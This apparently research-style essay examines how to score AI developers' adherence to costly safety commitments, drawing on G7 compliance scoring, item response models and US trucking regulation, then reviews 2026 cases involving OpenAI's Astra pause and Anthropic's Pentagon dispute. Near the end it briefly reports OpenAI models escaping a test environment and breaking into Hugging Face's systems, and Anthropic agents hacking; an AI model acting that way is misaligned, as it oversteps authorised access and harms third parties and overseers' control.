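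Kirton, who directs the G7 Research Group in Toronto, applied this rule to 20 promises from the 2025 summit in Kananaskis, Canada. Twelve of them were ambitious. Members' average compliance after six months was 75%, on a scale where full compliance earns 100%, partial compliance 50% and failure 0%. He reports averages of 78% for the ambitious promises and 35% for the others, and an "ambition-adjusted" score of 61%.

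These figures can't all be plain averages. If 20 promises average 75% and twelve of them average 78%, the other eight must average about 70%, twice the 35% Kirton reports. The individual results in the *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Interim Compliance Report* by van Nieuwstadt and Goheen (2026) also rule out 35% as a plain average, since even the eight lowest of the 20 scores average 57%.

The likely explanation is that Kirton gave the unambitious promises half credit. Half of 70% is 35%, and the adjusted score then follows:

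**(60% × 78%) + (40% × 35%) ≈ 61%**

Sorting the 20 promises by Kirton's own verbs supports this inference. One promise is hard to place because it contains both "support" and "promote", which he puts in different groups. If it counts as ambitious, the twelve ambitious promises average 78% and the other eight average 71%.

Half credit has the same side effect as the Okinawa method. A government that fully kept all 20 promises would score only 80%, because eight of them could earn at most half credit. Dividing the 61% by that maximum gives 76%, one point above the unadjusted score. The drop from 75% to 61% therefore comes entirely from the number of unambitious promises the leaders made, rather than from a failure to keep the ambitious ones.

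The *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) found that average compliance had risen to 80% by June 2026. With the same sorting and half credit, the adjusted score would be about 65%, which fits the earlier pattern.

An ambition-adjusted score of this kind is a reasonable measure of how much ambitious action a summit produced for each promise its leaders made. An adherence score instead measures how fully someone kept their promises. A reader who saw an AI developer's score fall from 75% to 61% after "adjusting for cost" would probably assume that the developer had broken expensive promises. Anyone who publishes an adjusted score should say what a perfect record would earn.

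### Strong verbs and real costs

Sorting promises by their verbs mostly shows that governments break ambitious promises less often than others. One would expect the reverse if ambitious promises cost more to keep.

| G7 promises | High ambition | Low ambition |
|---|---|---|
| 21 promises from the 1996 summit | 78% | 60% |
| 20 promises from the 2025 summit, final scores | 84% | 74% |
| Promises on energy | 86% | 81% |

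The first row comes from Kirton, the second from sorting the final Kananaskis scores by his verbs, and the third from *G7 France*, a 2026 volume on that year's summit. None of the three gaps is strong evidence alone. In 1996, two of the nine unambitious promises scored 25% each. One concerned enforcing United Nations resolutions on Iraq and Libya, and the other was an appeal for money for an energy project in Korea. Without those two, the unambitious promises would average 70% and the gap would shrink from 18 points to 8.

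A much larger study of the G20, a wider group of major economies, had similar results. *Raising compliance with G20 commitments*, by Kirton and Rapson, analysed 5,407 assessments of how well individual members had kept 277 promises between 2008 and 2018. After allowing for the size of each economy, the year and several other factors, they found that compliance was about 12% higher for promises with strongly binding words and about 15% lower for promises with a specific date.

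A date and a strong verb would both make a promise more ambitious on most of these scales, but dates were associated with lower compliance and strong verbs with higher compliance. A date does seem to make a promise harder to keep, since a government can't put the work off indefinitely and still describe it as in progress. The link between dates and lower compliance may not be general, because energy promises with deadlines had slightly above-average compliance in *G7 France*. Together, the factors that Kirton and Rapson studied explained only about 7% of the variation in compliance.

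The wording itself may help explain why strongly worded promises succeed. Kirton and Rapson suggest that binding language could create a shared sense of urgency, although they warn against assuming that it causes compliance. If they are right, a strong verb is some evidence of a government's determination but not of its costs.

Another possibility is that leaders save their strongest words for things they already intend to do. A minister whose government has a border bill ready has no reason to object to the word "enhance". A strong verb would then be a sign that the promise requires little beyond what the government already planned.

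The Kananaskis promises suggest that the verb in a promise has little to do with what the promise costs. Leaders promised to "promote" investment in quantum technology, which counts as ambitious, and every member complied fully, though many governments would presumably have funded a promising industry anyway. They also promised to "support" countries struggling with debt, which counts as unambitious even though it can mean giving up real money. Members scored 56% on that promise. The lowest score, 31%, was for a promise to "develop a roadmap" for trade in critical minerals. Writing a roadmap is cheap, so governments must have failed to do it for some reason other than expense, such as disagreement about what it should contain.

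Even Kirton, who devised the rule, finds it hard to apply consistently. In July, *The G7 Evian Summit's Strong Performance* (Kirton, 2026) described a promise that began "We support and are ready to contribute" as ambitious. In March he had listed both "support" and "stand ready" among the signs of low ambition. He may have been right to override the rule, since contributing to a peace deal could be expensive, but another scorer following the list would have rated the promise as low in ambition.

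The deeper problem is that ambition and cost use different baselines. Ambition compares a promise with what the government did before, while cost compares it with what the government would have done otherwise. For AI developers, the two can differ greatly. A company that has held back a dangerous model for a year and promises to continue has promised nothing new. But if its rivals start selling similar models, keeping that promise could become one of the most expensive things it does. A scorer who borrowed the G7 verb lists would give the promise half credit.

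The ambitious G7 promises may not have been the costly ones, so the evidence from them doesn't show that AI developers will keep costly promises as readily as less costly ones. It is a reason not to use a promise's wording as a substitute for its cost. The comparison with OECD forecasts is a better model for scoring AI commitments, though it takes far more work than sorting promises by their verbs.

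### The developer that promises little

Even if someone measured the costs accurately, there would still be a serious objection to publishing the results. Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch has argued that a "wall of shame" for broken promises discourages companies from making real promises that outsiders can check. He thinks a company that makes several such promises and breaks some tends to be better than one that never makes any.

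For instance, a hypothetical developer C makes only the two lowest-cost promises in the earlier example, to publish a system card and to allow outside testing, and keeps both.

| Weight of each promise | Developer A | Developer B | Developer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain count) | 75% | 50% | 100% |
| Tier number | 60% | 70% | 100% |
| Dollars | 6% | 99% | 100% |

C comes first under every weighting, including any set of importance weights, because it has broken no commitments. It ranks above B although it has given up $6m to keep its word and B has given up $420m. C's score is already 100%, so another promise can't raise it and could lower it. Its lawyers would therefore have good reason to advise against promising to delay a release.

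Von Furstenberg and Daniels saw a similar effect as partly desirable, since monitoring might discourage governments from making false promises. A developer that doesn't intend to pause does less harm by saying nothing than by leading others to rely on a pause. But the score also discourages promises from a developer that intends to pause and isn't certain it could bear the cost.

It is hard to know how strong this effect would be. The G7 offers a rough test, because the Toronto researchers have published compliance scores every year since 1996. By Kirton's rule, 93% of promises were ambitious in 1975, 51% in 1996 and 60% of the priority promises in 2025. In eight of the nine documents from the 2026 summit, 89 of 153 promises (58%) were ambitious, based on Kirton's counts for each document. The large decline came before annual scoring began, and there is no sign of a further decline since.

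This is only mildly reassuring, because the verbs may have stayed strong while the promises became easier to keep. G7 leaders also care more about voters than about their credibility with each other, as von Furstenberg and Daniels pointed out, so they may barely notice their scores. AI developers may care more about theirs if customers, staff or regulators use the scores.

One reply is to judge every developer against the same list of measures, whether or not it promised them. A suggested version is a table with a column for each developer and a row for each measure. A cell is black if the developer never promised the measure, orange if it promised the measure but hasn't done it, and green if it does it. If C neither ran an insider-threat programme nor delayed its release, it would score 50% by count, 30% by tier and 1% in dollars on the four measures used to judge A and B. A and B would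 keep their earlier scores.

That removes C's advantage, but the result is no longer an adherence score. C gets a zero for a delay it never promised, the same score A gets for a delay it promised and then abandoned. A reader could learn which company took more precautions, as from the AI Safety Index, but not which company's promises to trust. Separating orange from black takes promises into account again, but it oddly makes a company that promises everything and does nothing look better than one that honestly promises nothing.

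A common list also needs a common rule for when each measure is due. A's promise presumably said what would trigger a four-week delay. C made no such promise, so a scorer would have to decide when it should have delayed. Stein-Perlman saw the coloured table as progress, but said that nearly all commitments are too vague and too varied to compare. Because it is easy to talk about the future, he would rather people focused on what companies actually do.

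The G7 method of dividing by the number of promises is useful here, although it is misleading as a measure of adherence. If each promise is weighted by its tier divided by five, a system card counts for 0.2 and a delay for 0.8. C then scores 30%, level with A and behind B at 35%. Promising a delay as well would raise C's score to 47% if it kept the promise and lower it to 20% if it broke it. On average, C would gain from making the promise if it had at least a 38% chance of keeping it.

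This gives developers a reason to make expensive promises that they expect to keep, but also a reason to avoid cheap ones. If B made and kept another tier-1 promise, its score would drop from 35% to 32%. Some cheap promises are very valuable, like the biological weapons filter in the earlier example, and it would be perverse to discourage them.

The other reply is to abandon percentages and credit each developer with the total cost it has borne to keep its promises. A would have $26m, B $420m and C $6m. C now comes last, and no developer can lose credit by making a promise, whether cheap or expensive.

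A score based on total cost favours large companies, because the same decision costs them more. If two developers each delay a model by four weeks, one might lose $400m out of annual revenue of $10bn, and the other $40m out of $1bn. Dividing by revenue would treat them equally, since each loses 4% of its annual revenue. Total cost also rewards waste, because a developer that spends $20m on a security programme gets four times the credit of one that runs an equally good programme for $5m. To avoid this, scorers would need to use what a competently run programme would cost.

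The most serious fault is that a total of the costs a developer has borne leaves out broken promises. If B had also promised a $3bn pause and then broken that promise, its total would still be $420m. The simplest fix is to publish two totals for each developer, one for the promises it kept and one for those it broke.

| | Cost of kept promises | Cost of broken promises |
|---|---|---|
| Developer A | $26m | $400m |
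| Developer B | $420m | $6m |
| Developer C | $6m | $0 |

Readers can calculate the cost-weighted percentage from these two columns. The columns also show how little C promised, which its perfect record alone did not show. The second column still gives a cautious developer some reason to avoid making commitments. But a developer that avoids them will have little in the first column, and its customers and regulators can ask why.

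## Estimating how much cost a developer will bear

A scorer can use a breach record to estimate a developer's willingness to bear cost to keep its word, instead of computing a weighted share. This method treats each commitment like an exam question of known difficulty, which the developer passes by keeping the commitment and fails by breaking it. The scorer then looks for the level of willingness that best explains the results.

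The two methods can disagree sharply. To estimate how good a student is at maths, an examiner needs to know how likely strong and weak students are to get each question right. She doesn't have to give the hardest question 400 times as many marks as the easiest.

### A sharp cutoff

The simplest version assumes that every developer has a fixed limit, keeping all promises that cost less and breaking all those that cost more. The limit is then at least the cost of the most expensive promise the developer kept, and at most the cost of the least expensive one it broke. Developer A's limit lies between $20m and $400m. Developer C kept its only two promises, so its limit is at least $5m, with no known upper bound.

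Under this rule, a developer's result depends only on the most expensive promise it kept and the cheapest one it broke. A paid $20m for an insider-threat programme, so its $1m system card adds no information. A developer therefore can't improve its result by keeping many cheap promises. C has kept every promise, but all of them were cheap, so its estimate has a low floor and no ceiling, which reflects how little is known about C.

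The rule fails for developer B, whose floor of $400m is above its ceiling of $1m. Real records will probably contain similar contradictions, because companies are disorganised and people forget things. A usable model has to allow for a developer that sometimes breaks a promise it could easily afford to keep, or keeps one that looked too expensive.

### Adding chance

Examiners and psychologists deal with the same problem using item response models, which estimate a hidden trait from passes and failures on tests of different difficulty. The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published the simplest one in 1960. Applied to promises, it puts willingness and cost on a single scale:

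**log-odds of keeping a promise = willingness − cost**

The odds are the chance of keeping the promise divided by the chance of breaking it, and the log-odds are their natural logarithm. If a developer's willingness equals the cost, the log-odds are 0 and the developer has a 50% chance of keeping the promise. If its willingness exceeds the cost by 2, the odds are about 7.4 to 1, a chance of 88%. If its willingness falls short by 2, the chance is 12%. The units aren't dollars, so a scorer who starts with dollar figures would probably take logarithms first, so that going from $1m to $10m counts the same as going from $10m to $100m.

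*Reviving Campbell's Paradigm for Attitude Research*, a 2010 paper by the psychologists Florian Kaiser, Katarzyna Byrka and Terry Hartig, argues that researchers should measure the strength of an attitude by the costs a person overcomes to act on it. Many people who say they care about the environment will recycle a newspaper, but fewer will give up their car, and those who do presumably care more. The same reasoning applies to a company that says it cares about safety.

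Psychologists who use this model usually estimate an action's cost, which includes effort and inconvenience as well as money, from how few people do it. A scorer could rank AI developers' promises the same way, without dollar figures. Among the White House commitments, the insider-threat programme would rank as one of the hardest to keep, and reporting capabilities, which every company did, as one of the easiest.

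Pass rates are an unreliable guide to cost because companies can break promises for other reasons. G7 members did worst on their promise to write a roadmap for trade in critical minerals, which surely cost little. Pass rates alone would have made it look like the summit's most costly promise. For AI developers, it seems safer to estimate costs independently and use the model only to estimate developers' willingness to bear them.

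### What a single promise reveals

Suppose every developer is either reliable, with a willingness of 2, or unreliable, with a willingness of 0. Before looking at a developer's record, a scorer considers the two equally likely. The table shows how far one kept or broken promise should shift the scorer's log-odds towards "reliable".

| Cost of promise | Reliable developer keeps it | Unreliable developer keeps it | Shift if kept | Shift if broken | Gap |
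|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 98% | 88% | +0.11 | −1.89 | 2.0 |
| 0 | 88% | 50% | +0.57 | −1.43 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 50% | 12% | +1.43 | −0.57 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 12% | 2% | +1.89 | −0.11 | 2.0 |

Each shift is the logarithm of a ratio. A reliable developer keeps a promise of cost 2 half the time and an unreliable one keeps it 12% of the time, so seeing a developer keep it multiplies the scorer's odds that the developer is reliable by 4.2. The shift is the logarithm of 4.2, which is 1.43. Using logarithms lets the scorer add up the shifts from several promises.

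The fourth column fits the intuition behind cost weights. Nearly every developer keeps cheap promises, so keeping one is almost no evidence of reliability, while keeping an expensive promise is strong evidence.

The fifth column shows the opposite pattern. Breaking the cheapest promise shifts the log-odds by −1.89, while breaking the most expensive one shifts them by −0.11. Reliable developers break the cheapest promise 2% of the time and unreliable ones 12% of the time, so a breach is strong evidence that a developer is unreliable. Breaking the most expensive promise is very weak evidence because both kinds of developer usually break it.

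Cost weighting assumes the reverse. When commitments are weighted in dollars, B loses only 0.2% of its tested weight for failing to publish a $1m system card, while A loses 94% for failing to delay its release. But if a company won't spend $1m to keep its word, it is hard to see why anyone should trust it to keep a promise that would cost $400m.

### When a plain count is enough

The last column of the table has a surprising consequence. The gap between keeping and breaking a promise is 2.0 whatever the promise costs. This isn't a coincidence of the chosen numbers. The gap equals the reliable developer's log-odds of keeping the promise minus the unreliable developer's:

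**(2 − cost) − (0 − cost) = 2**

In this model, cost cancels out when two developers face the same tests. Each promise that one keeps and the other breaks is worth 2.0, whether it is a system card or a four-week delay. A scorer who knows only how many promises each developer kept can therefore rank them as well as one who knows which promises they were.

A and B had the same four tests. If the tests' costs on the model's scale are −2, 0, 2 and 4, the shifts add up as follows.

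| Promise | Cost | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a system card | −2 | +0.11 | −1.89 |
| Allow outside testing before release | 0 | +0.57 | −1.43 |
| Run an insider-threat programme | 2 | +1.43 | +1.43 |
| Delay a release by four weeks | 4 | −0.11 | +1.89 |
| **Total** | | **+2.0** | **0.0** |
| **Chance of being reliable** | | **88%** | **50%** |

A scores higher because it kept three promises and B kept two. The dollar weights gave the opposite result, 99% for B and 6% for A. Errors in the four cost estimates, however large, would change both totals by the same amount, so A would stay 2.0 ahead.

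Rasch's model provides an argument for equal weights that Wang and colleagues didn't make. The companies they scored had all made the same commitments, so under Rasch's model the number of indicators met is the best available summary of each company's record. The argument is weaker for companies that barely develop AI models, since some of the indicators never really applied to them.

The count of kept promises is sufficient only if the model is true, and B's record is a reason to doubt it. Under the model, a developer that keeps two promises out of four should nearly always keep the two least costly. Only about one in 3,500 developers with two kept promises would have kept the two most costly and broken the two least costly, whatever their willingness. A scorer who finds a real developer with B's record should suspect that something other than willingness and cost explains it before concluding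 that the developer is less willing than A.

### Developers that faced different tests

Costs matter again once developers have made different promises. Developer C was tested only on its promises of a system card and outside testing. Suppose developer D was tested only on its promises of an insider-threat programme and a four-week delay, and kept both.

| Developer | Promises kept | Plain count | Total shift | Chance of being reliable |
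|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 2 of 2, both expensive | 100% | +3.3 | 97% |
| A | 3 of 4 | 75% | +2.0 | 88% |
| C | 2 of 2, both cheap | 100% | +0.7 | 66% |
| B | 2 of 4 | 50% | 0.0 | 50% |

Neither a plain count nor any weighted share can separate C from D, because both developers kept every promise they were tested on. The item response model separates them easily. It also ranks A above C, although A broke a promise and C didn't. C came first under every weighting, but its caution gives it a weak result in this model.

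C would also risk very little by promising a four-week delay, since keeping that promise would add 1.9 to its total and breaking it would subtract only 0.1. This is a much better incentive for an honest developer that isn't sure it could bear the cost.

The simple model also gives dishonest developers an opening. A company could announce that it will pause training at some level of danger, enjoy the praise, and lose almost nothing when it breaks its word. This flaw arises because the model treats promises like exam questions, which are the same for everyone, even though developers choose their own promises. A developer that freely makes a costly promise and then breaks it has either misjudged itself or misled people. A good scorer would want to count that against it, but the simple model has no way to do so. Publishing the total cost of broken promises beside the estimate would at least keep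 such breaches visible.

### When weights are justified after all

Rasch's model assumes that every promise separates reliable developers from unreliable ones equally well. That is often false. Whether a company publishes a system card on time may depend mostly on who is on holiday, while a decision to hold back a finished model goes to the chief executive. A more general model gives each promise a second number, called its discrimination:

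**log-odds of keeping a promise = discrimination × (willingness − cost)**

The gap between keeping and breaking a promise is now twice its discrimination, so a promise with a discrimination of 3 counts three times as much as one with a discrimination of 1. If developers face the same tests, the best summary of a record is a count weighted by discrimination.

This puts B ahead only when the delay discriminates better than the system card and outside testing combined. For example, if the delay has a discrimination of 3 and the other promises have 1 each, B's weighted count is 4 and A's is 3. Someone who favours cost weights could argue that this condition is realistic, because companies take more care over expensive decisions than cheap ones.

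The opposite is also plausible. Whether a company delays a release may depend on what a rival announced that week or how much cash it has left, which have little to do with how it treats promises in general. Nobody has measured the discrimination of AI commitments, so weighting them by cost is a guess that discrimination rises in step with cost. Dollar weights imply that a four-week delay is 400 times as revealing as a system card, which is hard to believe.

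B's strange record suggests another reason to treat cheap and expensive promises differently, which is that they may test different traits. Cheap promises could mainly show whether a company is organised, and expensive ones whether it will give up money for safety. B would then be a badly organised company that is willing to make sacrifices. The online seller who delivers 200 phone cases and then steals the money for a laptop is more worrying. That seller delivered the cases to win trust for the theft, but a model with a single trait would treat the theft as a minor lapse.

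If there are two traits, a single score, weighted or not, can't describe both. A scorer could report separate scores for low-cost and high-cost promises. A reader deciding which developer to trust to pause development would rely mainly on the high-cost score, as defenders of cost weights would want.

Weights are also right, and no item response model is needed, when the aim is to calculate a total instead of judging character. A reader who wants to know how much harm a developer's breaches have done should weight each breach by its harm, and one who wants to know how much the developer has sacrificed should add up the dollars.

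### How the US government scores trucking companies

There isn't yet enough data on AI developers to settle which method works best, but there is for US trucking. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates US truck and bus companies, has scored those companies since 2010 to decide which to investigate. It has tried finely graded weights, an item response model and something close to a plain count, and it can check the results against later crashes. Its weights measure danger rather than the cost of compliance, so this tests weighting in general, not cost weights in particular.

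The data come from more than 3.5 million roadside inspections a year. The National Academies' *Improving Motor Carrier Safety Measurement* (2017) describes how the original scores work. Each type of violation has a severity weight from 1 to 10, meant to reflect its link to crashes. The weight rises by 2 if the violation leads the inspector to order the truck or driver off the road. FMCSA then multiplies the result by 3 if the violation is less than six months old, by 2 if it is between six months and a year old, and by 1 if it is between one and two years old. For most categories of violation, it divides the total by the number of relevant inspections, weighted by age in the same way.

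Suppose inspectors have checked three times whether a company's drivers were exceeding the limits on working hours. Three months ago they found a violation with a severity of 7 and ordered the driver off the road. Nine months ago they found nothing, and 18 months ago they found a violation with a severity of 5.

**score = ((7 + 2) × 3 + 5 × 1) ÷ (3 + 2 + 1) = 32 ÷ 6 ≈ 5.3**

FMCSA compares this score to those of companies with a similar number of inspections. Companies with bad enough scores can get a warning letter or be investigated.

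Two features of this formula would be useful in a score for AI developers. It includes inspections that found no violations, so a company gets credit for passing. It also gradually stops counting older violations, whereas a missed deadline in a breach record could count against an AI developer forever.

### Attempts to check the weights

Congress ordered a review of the scores in 2015, and a panel of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, published it two years later. The panel thought the general approach was sound but found little evidence for the severity weights, which experts first set by judgement and analysts then refined with data. The American Transportation Research Institute and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies, had each tested whether the most heavily weighted violations best predicted crashes, but according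 to the panel, their statistical models fitted the data poorly. The GAO found a clear link to later crashes for only 13 of 750 types of violation.

Part of the problem was that most of those 750 violations were rare, and 593 of them had each been committed by fewer than 1% of companies. Crashes depend on weather, roads and other drivers as well as on the company. Two inspectors could also record almost the same fault under different codes with very different weights.

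The panel nevertheless gave low priority to research on better weights, because the scores were "not extremely dependent" on them. It also defended counting violations that are unlikely to cause crashes, such as a broken minor light, because a company that often leaves lights broken may be careless about brakes too. Breaking a promise that is easy to keep is damning for the same reason. A light costs almost nothing to fix, so neglecting it is evidence of how a company treats its other duties.

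### The item response model for trucks

The panel recommended that FMCSA build an item response model within two years and adopt it if it did well at identifying unsafe companies. In the model, each company has a hidden level of safety, and each violation has one number for how common it is and another, its discrimination, which replaces its severity weight. The model estimates discrimination largely from which violations tend to occur together, so a violation gets a high number if the companies that commit it also commit many others. The National Academies explain that experts can supply starting values, but that these stop affecting the estimates once there is enough data.

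*Item Response Theory Example Using Motor Carrier Management Information System Data* (Spertus, 2017) describes a small trial that accompanied the proposal. The trial fitted the model to data on 35 types of unsafe driving violation at 865 companies, each with at least 100 vehicles. The violations differed in discrimination, but not in the way a severity scale would suggest.

| Speeding violation under state or local law | Discrimination |
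|---|---|
| 6–10 miles per hour over the limit | 0.76 |
| 11–14 miles per hour over the limit | 0.62 |
| 15 or more miles per hour over the limit | 0.46 |

The mildest of these offences was the best at separating safe companies from unsafe ones, which suggests that the most serious tests are not necessarily the most revealing. But Spertus gives no margins of error for these values and calls the model a toy, so the pattern may not be general.

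More importantly, the model added little to a plain count of violations. Spertus found that each company's estimated safety very closely matched its number of violations per inspection. Inspectors check every truck against much the same list, so the arithmetic for A and B would lead us to expect roughly this result. Neither measure predicted crashes well. The correlation between estimated safety and crashes per mile was 0.23, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

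### Why the regulator rejected the model

FMCSA built a full version with outside experts and finished studying it in 2019. In FMCSA's *Revised Carrier Safety Measurement System* (2023), the agency announced that it would not adopt the model, for five reasons:

- It mostly picked out small companies with few recorded violations and little time on the road. When FMCSA applied its existing rules on company size and minimum data, the model's results were similar to those of the old scores.
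- For unsafe driving, it didn't adjust for how many vehicles a company had or how far they travelled, and the companies it identified had much lower crash rates than those the old scores identified.
- Most people in the industry would not understand it.
- A company couldn't calculate its own result or see which violations had hurt it.
- It took four weeks to run, compared with two days for the old system.

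The reasons about accuracy are less conclusive than they look. The Academies' panel had proposed ranking companies by the certainty that they were unsafe, and expected this to make small companies very hard to flag because each has so little data. FMCSA found the opposite, so its result may depend on how it turned the model's estimates into a ranking. The missing adjustment for distance also seems fixable. Spertus had already suggested that miles travelled might be a better basis than inspections for offences such as speeding.

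The reasons about transparency are stronger, because a company that can't see how a violation affected its score can't easily dispute the score or improve it. Most of the few organisations that commented on the decision supported it, according to FMCSA's *Enhanced Carrier Safety Measurement System (SMS)* (2024). The Truck Safety Coalition disagreed and suggested running the model alongside the existing scores.

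After rejecting the model, FMCSA also decided to replace its ten-point severity scale, which critics had called too subjective. After testing alternatives, it chose a weight of 2 for violations that take a truck or driver off the road or can disqualify a driver, and a weight of 1 for all others. It concluded that giving each violation its own weight mattered less than recording that the violation had happened.

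Several industry groups objected that a two-point scale would hide the difference between minor and serious violations. FMCSA replied that badly run companies have many violations of every kind. Its crash figures for the two years after a trial run of each method give the objection only limited support.

| Group of companies | Crashes per 100 vehicles |
|---|---|
| National average | 5.00 |
| Flagged by the old scores | 7.08 |
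| Flagged using weights of 1 and 2 | 6.95 |
| Flagged using all the planned changes | 7.77 |

The 6.95 came from the best of three simplified schemes that FMCSA tried. It is slightly below the 7.08 for the old scores, but the agency doesn't present the two as a direct comparison, and they may differ in more than the weights. The rise to 7.77 in FMCSA's *New Prioritization Methodology* (2022) reflects nine changes together, so it doesn't prove that simpler weights are better. At most, we can conclude from these figures that FMCSA could drop a ten-point scale without losing much accuracy.

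FMCSA also merged 973 types of violation into 116 groups, because inspectors could cite the same faulty brake under several codes. It will now count each underlying problem once. The same double counting affects AI scorecards. A developer that rushes out a single model might skip its outside testing, publish its system card late and ignore its own review board. A scorer who treats these as three separate failures is counting one bad decision three times. The item response model has the same weakness, because it assumes that a company's outcomes are independent once its willingness is known.

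The changes don't seem to be in force yet. FMCSA's *Safety Measurement System (SMS) Methodology* (2026), revised in June, still describes the old categories.

### A few developers and a few promises

Weights matter far more for AI developers than for trucking companies, whose scores they hardly affected. The largest weight for a truck violation was ten times the smallest, or a little more with the extra points for taking a truck off the road. In dollars, A's broken promise weighed 400 times as much as its system card. A large trucking company also has hundreds of inspections, so an error in one weight usually has little effect on its score. A and B had only four tests each, and one of those tests decided the result.

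FMCSA's practical objections mostly don't apply with so little data, though. If a scorer fixes the costs in advance and estimates only willingness, the calculation fits in a spreadsheet and runs quickly. A developer could look up its promises in a table like the one above and see how much each one had helped or hurt its score.

The main obstacle is the shortage of data. According to the National Academies, the full truck model was meant to use 20 to 30 million observations to estimate hundreds of quantities. Wang and colleagues' study of the White House commitments contains 480 verdicts, which is one of the largest sets on AI developers. A Rasch model of those verdicts would have to estimate 16 levels of willingness and 30 levels of difficulty. It couldn't estimate the difficulty of reporting capabilities, because no company failed to do so. Estimating discrimination as well would add another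 30 unknowns.

Fixing the costs in advance helps, but the estimates are still imprecise. If A and B can have any level of willingness, not just 0 or 2, the best estimates are 3.1 for A and 1.0 for B, each with a standard error of about 1.5. The difference between them, 2.1, is no larger than its standard error, so a scorer can conclude little more than that A is probably more willing than B. Even in the most informative case, where the costs of the tests exactly match a developer's willingness, 16 tests would leave a standard error of 0.5.

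Developer C's willingness is even harder to estimate, because C passed every test. The model fits better the higher that willingness is assumed to be, so the best estimate is infinite. The usual remedy is to start from an assumption about developers in general. If most have a willingness near 0, with a standard deviation of 1, C's most likely value is about 0.5, and the uncertainty around it shrinks only from 1 to about 0.9. That estimate comes almost entirely from the assumption rather than from C's conduct.

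In *About item response theory models and how they work*, Sedransk says "it depends" whether an item response theory model beats the alternatives for trucks, partly because trucking companies differ so much. AI developers also differ, and there are far fewer of them.

One feature of the model is worth copying even where there is too little data to fit it properly. The National Academies proposed ranking companies by the probability that they truly belong among the worst, instead of by their estimated scores. In their invented example of five companies, one has the second-worst estimated score, but the estimate is so uncertain that the company has a 60% chance of belonging in the bottom two. Another has a slightly better score based on better data, and its chance is 96%, so the regulator should visit it first. A scorecard for AI developers could also report its results as probabilities of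 this kind. For A and B, this would show readers how little they can conclude from four promises.

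## Which costly commitments AI developers have kept and broken

Weighting AI developers' commitments by cost would matter little if the commitments only required publishing documents. Before 2026, few clear cases tested whether a developer would keep a costly commitment. That year, Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract because it wouldn't drop its limits on military use, and OpenAI stopped some of its training after a new model came close to a danger threshold in OpenAI's safety framework.

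### OpenAI's promise to halt development

Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI rates its models' dangerous abilities as High or Critical. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI promised to "halt further development" at that level until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

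On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached this level. It paused only the work on Astra that did not meet its new, stricter security requirements.

Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a wider pause. The company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The company was also reacting to a July accident in which its models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

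It is debatable whether OpenAI kept its promise. The framework requires a halt only until the company has specified adequate safeguards, not until it has put them in place. If OpenAI had already written its Critical standard by August 7, the pause went further than the promise required. If it hadn't, it should have stopped all work on Astra. OpenAI could also argue that the promise did not apply yet, since it confirmed only in September that Astra was Critical.

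Reporters mostly accepted that OpenAI was following its framework. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) said the steps matched the framework, and *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) described the slowdown as required by it. OpenAI seems to have kept or partly kept this commitment.

The pause was expensive, but probably much less so than the $3bn pause in the invented example. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" to its research without giving a figure. The Chinese business news outlet Yicai reported in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026) that chief executive Sam Altman said the pause would affect later releases but not the next one. It also reported OpenAI revenue of $5.7bn in the first quarter of 2026 and $6.7bn in the second.

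If all of that $1bn growth came from new models and the pause delayed future models by two weeks, OpenAI would earn roughly $150m less each quarter, or $600m a year, until it caught up.

Even that may overstate the cost of the promise in OpenAI's framework, because OpenAI might have paused without it. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own, although in February it had dropped its promise to pause.

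Anthropic's pause earns no credit in an adherence score because Anthropic had not promised to pause, and outsiders can't count on a company to repeat a decision it never committed to. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needs predictable and verifiable pacing rather than "ad hoc decisions to slow down".

### Two other expensive tests

Anthropic prohibits military use of its model for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Early in 2026, it gave up a Pentagon contract rather than allow unrestricted use. The contract was worth $200m, according to *OpenAI to deploy models in Pentagon classified network on February 28, 2026* (2026), a news item from the cryptocurrency exchange BingX.

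The government then went much further than cancelling the contract. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Voss reported in *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines* (2026) that a federal judge ruled this blacklisting unlawful in August. But in September an appeals court upheld a parallel designation under a different law, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explained in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026).

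This is the best example so far of a developer keeping an expensive promise, though it has weaknesses. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic was one of several companies that once banned military uses and then gradually reversed course, so it defended a narrower limit than the one it started with. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded that he did not know how the military had used the model in a strike that reportedly killed about 120 children. He maintained that the use did not cross the company's red lines, because a human made the final decision. Even a developer that is willing to refuse a contract can't be sure that a customer respects its limits if it can't see how the customer uses its model.

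The other expensive test came in September. OpenAI's framework commits it not to release highly capable models until it has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. Parks (2026) reported in *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns* that OpenAI had abandoned a newer version of Astra. The company said it did so because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the scope of what users had authorised.

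It is reasonable to count this promise as kept, but only OpenAI knows what standard it applied. Earlier in September it had released the first Astra, about four weeks after pausing work on it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* describes that model as Critical in cybersecurity and lists strengthened protections. Outsiders have to trust the company's judgement that the protections were sufficient for the first Astra but not in the other case.

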